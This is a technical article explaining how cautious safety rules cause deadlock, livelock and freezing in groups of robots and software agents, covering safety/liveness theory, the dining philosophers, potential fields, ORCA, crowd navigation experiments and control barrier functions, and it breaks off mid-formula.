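# Deadlock and paralysis from cautious safety rules in groups of robots, vehicles and AI agents

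## What it means for a group of safe agents to get stuck

A group of robots, vehicles or software agents can get stuck even when every member works correctly and obeys a sensible safety rule. Computer scientists first studied the problem in the 1960s, in programs that shared a printer or a disk, and developed most of the vocabulary engineers still use. Roboticists encountered it again when they put several machines on one floor. It has since appeared among driverless cars and among language models that share resources.

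Suppose two delivery robots arrive at opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for only one. Both run the same software, which has a rule that a robot must not enter a narrow place while another robot stands at the far end. The rule is sound, since a robot that ignored it might meet the other halfway with no room to pass. But here it makes each robot wait for the other to leave. Both robots follow the rule and they never collide, but neither gets through.

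An engineer who tested one robot at a time would probably miss this failure, because it happens only when the other party follows the same rule. If a person with a trolley is at the far end, the robot waits, the person walks through, and the robot continues.

### Safety and liveness

The usual terms for what went wrong in the corridor come from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which divides what one has to prove about a program with several simultaneous processes into two types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that the robots never collide. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that each robot eventually reaches the other end. Lamport's *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness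 as what it must eventually do.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness its exact definition and set it beside one for safety. They modelled a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$, and a property $P$ as a set of such runs. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run. Then $P$ is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair the damage:

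$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

And $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

A camera in the corridor can record a collision, but no finite recording can show that the robots will never get through, because one of them might move just after it ends. To know that they are stuck, an observer has to know their rules. Lamport makes this point about algorithms in general in *Liveness*, a chapter of his online tutorial.

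The same definitions explain why standing still satisfies so many safety rules. Alpern and Schneider represent a run that ends as one that repeats its final state forever, so a stopped robot still produces a valid run. The simplest sort of safety property is an invariant, which requires every state to lie in some safe set, such as the positions in which the two robots are at least half a metre apart. If the present state $s$ lies in that set, then the run $s\,s\,s \ldots$ satisfies the property. A proof of collision avoidance is therefore compatible with robots that never move. Lamport's tutorial gives the software version, in which an algorithm keeps two processes from being in the shared part of a program together by never letting any process in.

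The argument applies only to agents that can hold their state, which a parked robot can do and an aeroplane in flight cannot. Also, although stopping satisfies rules like the one against collisions, it can violate other safety properties under the formal definition. A deadline is one such property, as Lamport points out. A finite recording is enough to show that a robot failed to get through within two minutes, and a robot that stands still will fail. Alpern and Schneider also list freedom from deadlock as a safety property, with deadlock as the bad thing that must not happen.

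Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To see why, let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ be the set of all runs except those that lie in $\bar P$ but outside $P$. The intersection of $\bar P$ and $L$ is then exactly $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because if some finite beginning had no continuation in $L$, deleting all its continuations from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained $P$, which contradicts the choice of $\bar P$. Any complete description of what a group of robots should do therefore splits into a part about what must never happen and a part about what must eventually happen, and verifying the first part does not establish the second.

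Control engineers have adopted the distinction between safety and liveness. In *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026) define safety as staying inside a safe set at all times, and liveness as coming within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the goal after some finite time and remaining there. In their design, a planner issues commands and a low-level controller carries them out. The controller keeps the system safe whatever the planner commands, even if the command stays frozen at its last value. Liveness depends on both layers and requires their timing to be compatible. This is roughly the situation in the corridor, where one careful party can ensure safety but needs the other's cooperation to make progress.

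### Deadlock and livelock

Agents are deadlocked when they have stopped short of their goals and will stay stopped unless something outside intervenes. The NYU lecture notes *Operating Systems* (2000) define deadlock more narrowly, for computer processes, as a state in which every member of a set is waiting for an event that only a member of the set can cause. The corridor robots meet both definitions.

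In a livelock, the agents keep moving or changing their decisions but make no progress. Suppose the two robots back off a metre whenever they detect each other, pause for five seconds and come forward again. If their timing matches, they can repeat this until their batteries run out.

Dijkstra (1971), in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, described a case in software that he called "After you"-"After you" blocking. Several processes share a counter that starts at 0. To enter its critical section (the stretch of program that only one process may run at a time), a process adds 1 to the counter. If the result is 1, the process enters, and it subtracts its 1 when it leaves. Otherwise it subtracts its 1 and tries again. Two processes can never be inside together, so the scheme is safe. But suppose process B adds 1 while process A is inside, which brings the counter to 2. A leaves,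 lowering the counter to 1, then returns and adds 1 again before B has subtracted its own. A gets 2 and can't enter. From then on, each process can keep adding its 1 while the other's is still in the counter, so the counter alternates between 1 and 2 and neither process enters the empty critical section. This timing is improbable, but Dijkstra rejected the scheme because he wanted such a sequence to be impossible.

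Writers use the word "deadlock" inconsistently. Lamport notes that in the literature on critical sections, "deadlock freedom" normally rules out livelock too. It requires that whenever some process is trying to enter, some process eventually gets in. This is a liveness property, whereas the deadlock freedom on Alpern and Schneider's list is a safety property. For machines, it helps to distinguish agents that have stopped from agents that keep moving without making progress, because an alarm that goes off when a robot has not moved for a minute will detect a deadlock but miss a livelock.

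### The dining philosophers

The best-known model of deadlock is a story about five philosophers. Dijkstra devised it in 1965 and Tony Hoare gave it its present wording, according to *Dining Philosophers*, a teaching page from Loyola Marymount University.

In Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, five philosophers sit around a table and alternate between thinking and eating. Each needs two forks to eat, and there is only one fork between each pair of neighbours, so two neighbours can never eat at the same time. Dijkstra first considered a program he called very naive. A hungry philosopher picks up the left fork, waiting for it if a neighbour has it, then picks up the right fork in the same way, eats, and puts both down. This program always keeps neighbours from eating at the same time. But if all five get hungry at once, each picks up the left fork and then waits for the right one, which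 a neighbour is holding. Nobody puts a fork down before eating, so all five wait forever, even though none of them has broken the safety rule.

In the same year Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that all have to hold for a deadlock of this kind:

- Mutual exclusion: tasks claim exclusive control of the resources they need. Only one philosopher can use a fork.
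- Waiting while holding: tasks keep what they already have while they wait for more. The philosopher hangs on to the left fork.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from its holder before the holder has finished with it.
- Circular wait: there is a ring of tasks in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

They also applied the list to road traffic. Four cars block the four corners of a square, each waiting to move into the space the car ahead occupies. The resource is the space under a car. Two cars cannot share a space, a car cannot give up its space before it has the next one, and no car can move unless somebody outside removes one.

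Whether the four conditions are also enough to produce a deadlock depends on how many copies of each resource exist. The NYU notes warn that they are not sufficient, while Coffman and colleagues distinguish two cases. They draw a graph with a point for each resource and an arrow from one resource to another whenever some task holds the first and requests the second. If there is only one copy of each resource and the other three conditions hold, a deadlock exists exactly when the arrows form a closed loop. If there are several interchangeable copies, a loop may be harmless, because a task outside it can finish and release its copy. A particular patch of road is always a single copy, so the first case applies to moving machines.

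Deadlock is also harder to prevent in moving machines than in programs in one respect. For machines, mutual exclusion is the collision rule that two robots may not occupy the same place. A designer who keeps that rule has to remove one of the other three conditions for deadlock.

### Breaking the circle

Coffman and colleagues describe a way to prevent each of those three conditions, and credit the set to another researcher, Havender. One way is to make every task request all the resources it needs at once and start only when it has them all. A philosopher would then take both forks at once or neither. The drawback is that tasks hold resources idle before they need them. Another way is to make a task that is refused a resource release what it holds and ask again later. This suits resources whose state is easy to save and restore. It can also lead to livelock, since five philosophers who all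 put down their left forks at the same moment can all pick them up again together.

The remaining method is to pick up the forks in a fixed order. The forks are numbered 0 to 4 around the table, and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Anyone who holds one fork and waits for another is then waiting for a higher number. In a ring of waiting philosophers, the numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to the start, which is impossible. Only the philosopher between fork 4 and fork 0 behaves differently from before, reaching for the right fork first. If all five get hungry together, this philosopher competes with a neighbour for fork 0. If the neighbour wins, the loser waits without holding a fork, so the philosopher on its other side can take fork 4 and eat, and the forks then come free one after another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026),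 which has language models play the philosophers, lists the fixed order and the single reversed philosopher as separate remedies, but they are the same with this numbering.

To avoid deadlock, some agent has to behave differently from the others. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no program can guarantee freedom from deadlock if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state, have no central coordinator and never act at random. Their argument lets the philosophers take turns, with one elementary action each per round. If all are in the same situation at the start of a round, all are in the same situation at the end of it. If one philosopher held two forks at the end of a round, they all would, but there are not enough forks for that. In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, each hungry philosopher tosses a coin to choose left or right, waits for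 that fork, and puts it down again if the other one is not free. With probability one the symmetry breaks and somebody eats, even if an adversary who knows all past coin tosses decides who acts when.

Two delivery robots from the same production line, with the same software and no dispatcher, are close to the case that Lehmann and Rabin ruled out. Real robots differ slightly in position and timing, which may settle who goes first. The theorem is about what a designer can guarantee, not how often a real pair gets stuck.

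A rule that keeps the group moving can still leave one member waiting forever. Dijkstra's own solution to the dining philosophers problem lets a hungry philosopher eat as soon as neither neighbour is eating. It cannot deadlock, but as Dijkstra pointed out, two neighbours who take turns eating can starve the philosopher between them. Lehmann and Rabin's simple coin-tossing program has the same weakness.

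### Four kinds of standstill

The dining philosophers are a model of circular wait. Three other mechanisms also stop groups of machines, and the result looks much the same from outside.

| Standstill | What keeps the agents in place | Example | What could get them moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular wait | Each agent holds what the next one needs | Four cars at the corners of a square, each waiting for the space ahead | An order of precedence, or one car that backs up |
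| Undesired equilibrium | A safety filter, the layer that corrects unsafe commands, cancels the push toward the goal | A robot whose goal lies straight behind a pillar comes to rest in front of the pillar | A different filter, or a nudge to one side |
| Freezing | The agent judges every available action unsafe | A robot at the edge of a dense crowd predicts a possible collision on every path | Better predictions, or a model in which people make room |
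| Backlog | Requests for human help arrive faster than answers | Forty agents wait for one supervisor who clears ten requests an hour | More staff, or fewer requests |

Control theorists have proved that common types of safety filter can have undesired equilibria, and roboticists call the crowd example the freezing robot problem. Either problem can affect a lone robot, which has no other agent to wait for. A robot stopped by a crowd or waiting for a backlogged supervisor is not necessarily deadlocked in the strict sense, because the crowd may thin out and the supervisor may catch up.

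The remedies do not carry over from one kind to another. Giving one robot priority resolves the standoff in the corridor but does not help a robot that has stopped in front of a pillar, because there is no other robot to take precedence over. Extra supervisors shorten a backlog, but they help with a circular wait only if they have the authority to order one of the waiting agents to reverse. The kinds can also combine. For example, a car that has stopped to wait for a remote operator's answer may occupy the space that the next car needs, and the backlog then grows into a circular wait.

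An incident has to be classified before it can count as evidence. A jam that began because there were too few operators does not support a theorem about safety filters, nor does the theorem help anyone decide how many operators to hire. Film of ten stationary cars would look much the same for every kind of jam. Telling them apart takes logs that show what each car was waiting for and whether its own rules still allowed it any action.

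## Early collision avoidance: local traps, oscillation and freezing, 1985 to 2015

In the early 1980s, a high-level program usually planned a collision-free path for a robot, and the low-level controller that drove the motors only followed it. Planning was far too slow for quick reactions, so robots had difficulty working fast among moving objects. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, proposed letting the low-level controller avoid obstacles itself.

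### Potential fields

Khatib's method, the artificial potential field, moves the robot as if imaginary forces acted on it. The goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. For one obstacle, the forces come from a potential

$$U(x) = \tfrac12 k\,\|x-x_d\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\eta\left(\frac1\rho-\frac1{\rho_0}\right)^2,$$

where $x$ is the robot's position, $x_d$ the goal and $\rho$ the distance to the obstacle, while $k$ and $\eta$ set the strengths of the two forces. The second term applies only within a distance $\rho_0$ of the obstacle, and it grows without limit at the surface. The force is $-\nabla U$, so the robot moves downhill. This takes so little computation that Khatib's robot arm could update its motor commands 225 times a second and dodge moving obstacles.

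If an obstacle stands directly between the robot and its goal, attraction pulls the robot toward the obstacle, repulsion pushes it back, and at some distance the two forces cancel. Whether the robot stays there depends on the obstacle's shape. If the robot shifts slightly to one side while keeping the same distance from the obstacle, the repulsive term stays the same. At a round pillar, this shift brings the robot nearer to the goal, so the potential falls and the robot continues around the pillar. The same shift along a long flat wall takes the robot further from the goal, and the forces bring it back.

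The resting point at the wall is a local minimum, so it traps any robot that comes close. The resting point at the pillar is a saddle point, which traps only a robot that approaches exactly along the line through the goal and the pillar's centre. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) gives a numerical example with a similar potential. With the goal at $(0,0)$ and a pillar of radius 1 centred at $(4,0)$, the saddle is at $(5.6865,\,0)$, about 0.69 units behind the pillar as seen from the goal.

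Khatib warned that in a cluttered space the local minima could bring the robot to a stable stop before its goal. He wanted a high-level planner to deal with them by supplying intermediate goals.

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, added three more faults after experiments with CARMEL, a 125 kg robot that drove at up to 0.8 metres per second. One concerned doorways. The repulsion from the two doorposts adds up to a force that points away from the opening, so the robot may turn away from a gap it could fit through. The other two were oscillations, beside a wall and in a narrow corridor. A robot steers with some delay, so it overshoots, comes too close to the wall, and overshoots again on the way back. For travel alongside a wall, Koren and Borenstein derived the stability condition

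$$N\,V\,(T_s + T) < 1,$$

where $N$ measures how sharply the commanded direction changes with the distance to the wall, $V$ is the speed, $T_s$ the lag of the steering motor and $T$ the time between updates. A fast, heavy robot close to a wall easily violates it. In a narrow corridor where one wall jutted out, CARMEL began to swing from side to side and ended in a collision, although in a wider corridor it adjusted smoothly. (The walls existed only in the robot's map, to make the runs repeatable.) Koren and Borenstein thought other researchers had overlooked the problem because they worked in simulation or drove slowly. They gave up potential fields altogether.

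### Why some resting points are unavoidable

A better potential can remove the local minima, but no smooth force field can bring the robot to its goal from every starting point if there is an obstacle to go around. *Stability and stabilization* illustrates this with a dog that wants to reach a cat on the far side of an obstacle. Somewhere the dog has to choose abruptly between going left and going right, which a smooth rule doesn't allow.

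If a robot that starts at one end of an arc behind the obstacle reaches the goal by the left, and one that starts at the other end reaches it by the right, then under a smooth rule at least one starting point on the arc leads to the goal by neither route. Robots that start very close together follow nearly the same path, so if one reaches the goal by the left, so do its near neighbours, and the same holds on the right. The starting points that lead left and those that lead right therefore form two open sets with no point in common. Each set contains one end of the arc, and two such sets cannot cover a connected arc.

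In a flat, walled room, topology also sets a minimum number of resting points besides the goal. A resting point that attracts from all sides counts as $+1$, and a saddle counts as $-1$. If the field pushes the robot away from every wall and there are $M$ separate obstacles, the total must be $1-M$. The goal contributes $+1$, so the others must sum to $-M$, which requires at least one saddle per obstacle. Designers have accepted this, and *Avoidance of Concave Obstacles through Rotation of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2023) requires only that the unavoidable resting point at each obstacle be a saddle and that there be no others.

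Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, showed how to reach that optimum for a point-sized robot in a round workspace with any number of round obstacles that do not touch. They called their potential a navigation function. Its only minimum is at the goal, and it takes its highest value, 1, everywhere on the boundary. Their construction amounts to

$$\varphi(q) = \frac{\|q-q_d\|^2}{\left(\|q-q_d\|^{2k} + \beta(q)\right)^{1/k}},$$

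where $q$ is the robot's position, $q_d$ the goal, and $\beta$ a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. Each factor is positive in free space and zero on its own boundary.

Raising the exponent $k$ makes the pull of the goal dominate over most of the space and moves the unwanted resting points toward the surfaces of the obstacles. Rimon and Koditschek showed that the potential at a resting point close to a surface falls in some direction along that surface, so the point is not a minimum. They proved that every such workspace has a threshold for $k$ above which none of the unwanted resting points is a minimum. The robot then reaches its goal without a collision from all starting points except a set of measure zero, where a randomly placed robot has zero probability of starting.

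*Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990) extended the result to every space that one can smoothly deform into a room with round obstacles. *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1990) gave explicit recipes for obstacles made of overlapping star-shaped pieces. These constructions require a perfect map, which Rimon and Koditschek considered unrealistic.

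Only a measure-zero set of starting points leads to a saddle, but a robot that starts near that set still slows down as it passes the saddle. If its sideways offset grows at a rate $\lambda$ per second, starting a thousand times closer to the critical line adds about $7/\lambda$ seconds. The theorems also cover only a single robot among stationary obstacles.

### Two robots that avoid each other

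For moving obstacles, Fiorini and Shiller's velocity obstacle (1998) became a standard tool. It works with velocities instead of forces. Let robot A and robot B be discs with radii $r_A$ and $r_B$ at positions $p_A$ and $p_B$. The velocity obstacle that B creates for A contains every velocity that would make A hit B if B kept its present velocity $v_B$:

$$VO = \{\,v : \|(p_A + vt) - (p_B + v_B t)\| < r_A + r_B \text{ for some } t>0\,\}.$$

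A then picks the velocity outside this set that is closest to the one it prefers. This works well if B is a cart that doesn't react to A. If B runs the same program, the assumption that B keeps its velocity is false, and the two robots can start to swing back and forth.

Suppose two robots meet head-on and will miss each other if they move apart sideways at 0.2 metres per second. Each assumes the other will go straight, so each veers to its own left at 0.2 metres per second. They are now separating at 0.4, twice the speed they need. At the next update, each robot calculates that the other's swerve alone is enough to avoid a collision, so both return to their preferred courses. This puts them back on a collision course, and both veer again. Like the processes in Dijkstra's "After you" example, the robots change their decisions in step, but they still move forward.

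Reciprocal velocity obstacles, which van den Berg and colleagues introduced in 2008, stop the oscillation by having each robot make half of the change needed to avoid a collision and assume that the other will make the rest. To test a new velocity $v'$ when its present velocity is $v$, a robot checks whether $2v'-v$ lies in the ordinary velocity obstacle. This doubles the robot's own change to account for the other's. In the example, each robot now veers at 0.1. If A then considers going straight again, it assumes that B would do the same, which would lead to a collision. So both robots hold their course.

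ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a later method from the same line of work, turns the split into a constraint that works for many robots at once. For each neighbour, a robot computes the smallest change $u$ in their relative velocity that rules out a collision for the next $\tau$ seconds, and takes responsibility for half of it. Its new velocity $v$ has to satisfy

$$\left(v - (v_A + \tfrac12 u)\right)\cdot n \ge 0,$$

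where $v_A$ is its present velocity and $n$ is the direction that leads out of the velocity obstacle. Each neighbour thus rules out half of the plane of possible velocities, and the robot picks the permitted velocity nearest to its preferred one. If all robots follow the rule and each can satisfy all its constraints, none of them collide during those $\tau$ seconds. In a very dense group the constraints may leave no velocity at all, and the robot has to settle for the one that violates them least. Researchers still use ORCA as a baseline.

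The split depends on both robots choosing compatible sides. Normally they do, because the geometry that makes left the smaller detour for A also makes left the smaller detour for B. In an exactly head-on meeting neither side is smaller, and ORCA can produce a deadlock. When the robots approach from far away, the smallest change that prevents a collision is at first to brake, not to sidestep. With a gap $g$ between them, the rule limits their closing speed to $g/\tau$. Both prefer to go straight ahead, so they close at exactly that limit:

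$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}, \qquad g(t) = g_0\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

If the limit starts to bind at a gap of one metre and $\tau$ is two seconds, the gap is 37 centimetres after two seconds and 14 after four. The robots never touch and never pass. (Control barrier functions, which came into use later, limit the approach to danger in the same way.)

In open space this standstill is unstable, like the saddle point behind the pillar. A slight sideways offset between the robots tilts the constraint, which pushes them further apart sideways until they can pass. Sensor noise or a small random change to each robot's preferred velocity is usually enough to start this. Neither helps in a corridor only wide enough for one robot, because there is no room to pass. One robot would have to reverse, but each robot's preferred velocity points forward, and the closest permitted velocity is zero.

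### The freezing robot problem

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tried reciprocal velocity obstacles in a university cafeteria and found the method unsuitable. Noisy tracking data made the robot behave erratically, and at times it failed to respond to a single person walking straight at it. Reciprocal methods such as ORCA also assume that everybody chooses velocities by the same rule, which people don't do.

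The usual alternative was to predict each person's path and plan a route through the gaps. In a dense enough crowd, a robot using this method stops or makes needless detours, even though a person could walk through. Trautman and Krause described this freezing robot problem in 2010, and *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) sets out the argument in detail.

Uncertainty about where pedestrians will move is an obvious possible cause of freezing. A simple tracker assumes that a pedestrian continues at a constant velocity, subject to random accelerations. Its uncertainty grows with each step it predicts ahead, because there are no new measurements to reduce it. If the standard deviation of the velocity estimate is 0.3 metres per second in each direction, the standard deviation in position three seconds ahead is at least 0.9 metres. A circle with a radius of two standard deviations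 then covers about 10 square metres, and a few such circles can fill a room. Several research groups therefore worked on better models of individual pedestrians or simply capped the predicted uncertainty.

Trautman argued that this only postpones the problem. The planner picks the robot path $f^{(R)}$ with the lowest expected cost, given the observations $z$ so far:

$$J(f^{(R)} \mid z) = \int c\left(f^{(R)}, f^{(1)}, \ldots, f^{(n)}\right)\, p\left(f^{(1)}, \ldots, f^{(n)} \mid z\right)\, df.$$

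Here $f^{(1)}$ to $f^{(n)}$ are the paths of the $n$ people, and $c$ is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. If the planner has perfect predictions, the integral reduces to the value of $c$ for a robot path among $n$ known paths. As $n$ grows and the floor area stays the same, those paths take up more of the space, so the value of $c$ for even the best robot path keeps rising, and uncertainty can only increase it.

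In a smaller example, without a dense crowd, three people walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder. A planner given a supposedly perfect prediction of their paths finds no gap and sends the robot around them, although they would have stepped apart to let it through. The prediction leaves out the robot's effect on the people, so it gives the paths they would take if the robot were not there.

According to the argument, better prediction of each person separately cannot prevent freezing at every crowd density. Trautman grants that tighter predictions work well in sparse crowds, but the argument does not establish how dense a crowd has to be before the robot freezes.

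### A joint model of robot and crowd

One way to include people's reactions is to predict how they will respond to any path the robot takes. Trautman rejected this because the planner could then assume that everybody will give way, which would make for an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot. Instead he treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and modelled all the paths together:

$$p\left(f^{(R)}, f \mid z\right) = \frac1Z\,\psi\left(f^{(R)}, f\right)\prod_{i} p\left(f^{(i)} \mid z^{(i)}\right).$$

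The product runs over the robot and all the people. Each factor is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole paths, and describes where that individual would go alone. $Z$ is a normalising constant. The function $\psi$ connects the paths. For every pair of individuals and every moment, it contains a factor

$$1 - \alpha\,e^{-d^2/2h^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and drops to $1-\alpha$ when they coincide, so combinations of paths that nearly collide become improbable. The width $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$ its strength.

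The program searches for the most probable combination of paths, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination. The program then repeats the search with new observations. If a person keeps walking and shows no sign of making room, the observations gradually outweigh the model's built-in assumption that people will cooperate, and the robot goes around. The robot's share of the avoidance therefore depends on what people appear to be doing, whereas ORCA fixes each robot's share at one half.

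### The cafeteria experiments

Trautman and his co-workers tested the model during lunch at a Caltech dining hall. A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through a 20-square-metre area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain while between five and thirty people got their food. Overhead cameras tracked the people, and the planner received the tracks of the five most likely to collide with the robot. Patrons barely noticed the robot at its original low height, so the team gave it a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Over about three months they attempted around 800 runs and completed 488.

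An operator walked near the robot. If it came within a metre of somebody and neither party was making progress toward avoiding a collision, the operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe. Trautman and colleagues compared five ways of driving:

| Driver | How it treats people | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | Ignores their reactions to the robot, but allows for several possible destinations | 80 of 126 (63%) |
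| Joint model, basic version | Expects them to make room, with one destination per person | 25 of 89 (28%) |
| Joint model, several destinations | Expects them to make room and allows for several possible destinations | 21 of 108 (19%) |
| Reactive planner | Predicts them half a second ahead and drives straight at the highest safe speed | None, by design |
| Human with remote control | Uses their own judgement | None of 85, by definition |

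The first two rows are the best test of Trautman's argument, and they show that modelling cooperation mattered more than modelling individuals. The noncooperative planner had the better model of individual people because it allowed for several destinations, but its rate of unsafe runs was more than twice the cooperative planner's.

The reactive planner is the clearest example of freezing. It discarded every speed that carried too high a risk of collision but could always choose to stand still, so it kept the robot safe without ensuring that it made progress (liveness). When a run began at a density of 0.55 people per square metre, the robot barely moved forward, and at higher densities it stopped until the crowd thinned out.

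When the noncooperative planner found no path through the crowd, it often sent the robot along the edge of the room, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the wall. Caution about people made the robot less safe overall, and more than 80% of the planner's runs were unsafe at densities of 0.55 and above.

Near a density of 0.8, the joint model was still safe in just over half of its runs, but at higher densities, with patrons almost shoulder to shoulder, all the autonomous planners consistently failed. Trautman and colleagues conclude that the version with several destinations performed comparably to human drivers at densities near 1. Given those failures, this can apply to travel time at most, not to safety. They also normalised their densities so that 1 meant a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, which makes the figures hard to compare with those of other studies. The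 operator's presence probably changed how people behaved, as the researchers acknowledge.

The robot with the joint model never stood still. If a collision was imminent, it stopped driving forward but kept turning to look for a way out. During one run, a patron noticed this and moved round with it, always staying in front. This livelock, which the team called the "robot dance", lasted as long as the patron kept it up.

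### Avoiding the places where robots freeze

Later researchers also tried to reduce freezing without counting on people to cooperate. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) had the robot steer away early from places where it was likely to get stuck. A depth camera tracks the pedestrians ahead, and the program picks out those about to cross the robot's path, defined as walking toward its centre line within 45 degrees of straight across. It predicts where they will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions. The robot then turns by the smallest angle that keeps it out of this zone. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, handles ordinary collision avoidance.

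In simulations and on two kinds of real robot, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues measured over 80% less freezing with Frozone than with earlier methods in difficult scenes, and up to 50% more successful runs. This is consistent with Trautman's argument, which allows for gains at moderate densities, since Frozone is designed for crowds of up to about one person per square metre. It is better at preventing freezing than at helping a robot that people have already surrounded. Unless those people cooperate, the robot would have to retrace its path and plan a new one, which typically requires a map of the whole area and of everyone moving in it.

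## Control barrier functions and the proof that they can cause deadlock, 2014 to 2023

Engineers who program a team of robots usually write the task first, such as moving in formation, and then add a collision-avoidance routine. With few robots, the routine seldom interferes, but as the space gets more crowded, the robots spend more time avoiding each other and less on the task. The roboticist Magnus Egerstedt said of crowded teams, in Georgia Tech's *Team of Robots Learns to Work Together, Without Colliding* (2016), that "they eventually just stop moving". He and his co-workers proposed a filter, based on control barrier functions (CBFs), that changes a robot's motion only when a collision is close. The filter turned out to cause standstills too.

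### Why control barrier functions were welcomed

A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the system's state that is non-negative where the state is safe and negative where it is not. If the system starts in a safe state, the controller has to keep $h$ from falling below zero. Forbidding any decrease in $h$ would be stricter than necessary. If $h$ measures a robot's distance from a wall, the robot could never move toward the wall, even from the other side of the room.

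In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada proposed a more permissive type of CBF and applied it to adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a chosen speed but keeps its distance from the car ahead. A simple form of the permissive rule is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Under this rule, $h$ may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If the rule holds at every moment, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, so a system that starts safe stays safe. If a disturbance pushes the system into an unsafe state, $h$ is negative and the rule's right-hand side is positive, so $h$ must rise.

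This proof does not depend on what the robot is trying to do. An engineer can take any nominal controller (the part that pursues the task and ignores safety) and add a filter after it that enforces the rule. The filter picks the command closest to the nominal one among those that satisfy the rule, so a nominal command that already satisfies it passes through unchanged. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) calls this "minimally invasive".

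In *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* (2015), Borrmann, Wang and colleagues applied the method to groups of robots. They called the safety rules that the robots' commands must satisfy "barrier certificates", and offered a centralised version, in which one computer filters all the commands, and a decentralised version that needs less computation. MathWorks has since turned the 2017 certificates into a ready-made block for its simulation software. In its example, three robots reach their targets while staying at least 0.7 metres apart.

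### Building the filter

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse a simple version of the filter, in which each robot is a point whose velocity the controller sets directly. Robot $i$ is at position $p_i$ and has its goal at $p_{d_i}$. Its nominal controller commands the velocity

$$\hat u_i = -k_i\,(p_i - p_{d_i}),$$

so the robot heads straight for its goal and slows down as it gets closer. The constant $k_i$ is the gain, and a robot with a higher gain drives faster at the same distance from its goal.

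For each pair of robots, the safety function is the squared distance between them minus the square of a safety margin $D_s$:

$$h_{ij} = \|p_i - p_j\|^2 - D_s^2.$$

It is zero when the robots are exactly $D_s$ apart. Its rate of change is $2(p_i-p_j)\cdot(u_i-u_j)$, where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the velocities, so the rule $dh/dt \ge -\gamma h$ becomes

$$-(p_i-p_j)\cdot(u_i-u_j) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,h_{ij}.$$

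This inequality contains both velocities, but each robot controls only its own. The two robots therefore divide it equally:

$$-(p_i-p_j)\cdot u_i \le \frac{\gamma}{4}h_{ij}, \qquad (p_i-p_j)\cdot u_j \le \frac{\gamma}{4}h_{ij}.$$

If each robot satisfies its half of the constraint, the two inequalities add up to the original, and the pair is safe. The robots only have to sense each other's positions. As with ORCA, the guarantee assumes that the other robot does the same.

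When two robots are a distance $D$ apart, this rule limits each robot's speed toward the other to

$$\frac{\gamma\,(D^2-D_s^2)}{4D}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second and a margin of 1 metre, the limit is 0.67 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, 0.21 at 1.5 metres, and zero at 1 metre. The rule does not restrict sideways or backward motion.

Each robot then solves a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities:

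$$u_i^* = \arg\min_{u}\;\|u-\hat u_i\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad -(p_i-p_j)\cdot u \le \frac{\gamma}{4}h_{ij}\;\text{ for every } j \ne i.$$

As in ORCA, every neighbour rules out half of the plane of velocities. The robot repeats the calculation many times a second.

In Grover and his co-authors' formulation, safety is a constraint that every solution must satisfy, while the goal appears only in the quantity to minimise. A solution far from the nominal command is therefore still valid. Zero velocity is always permitted as long as the robots are at least $D_s$ apart. The program also optimises only for the present moment, so it cannot find a detour that would help the robots later.

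Wang and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which robots control their acceleration and need time to brake. Their safety function for a pair is

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{2(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)\,(\|\Delta p_{ij}\|-D_s)} \;-\; c_{ij},$$

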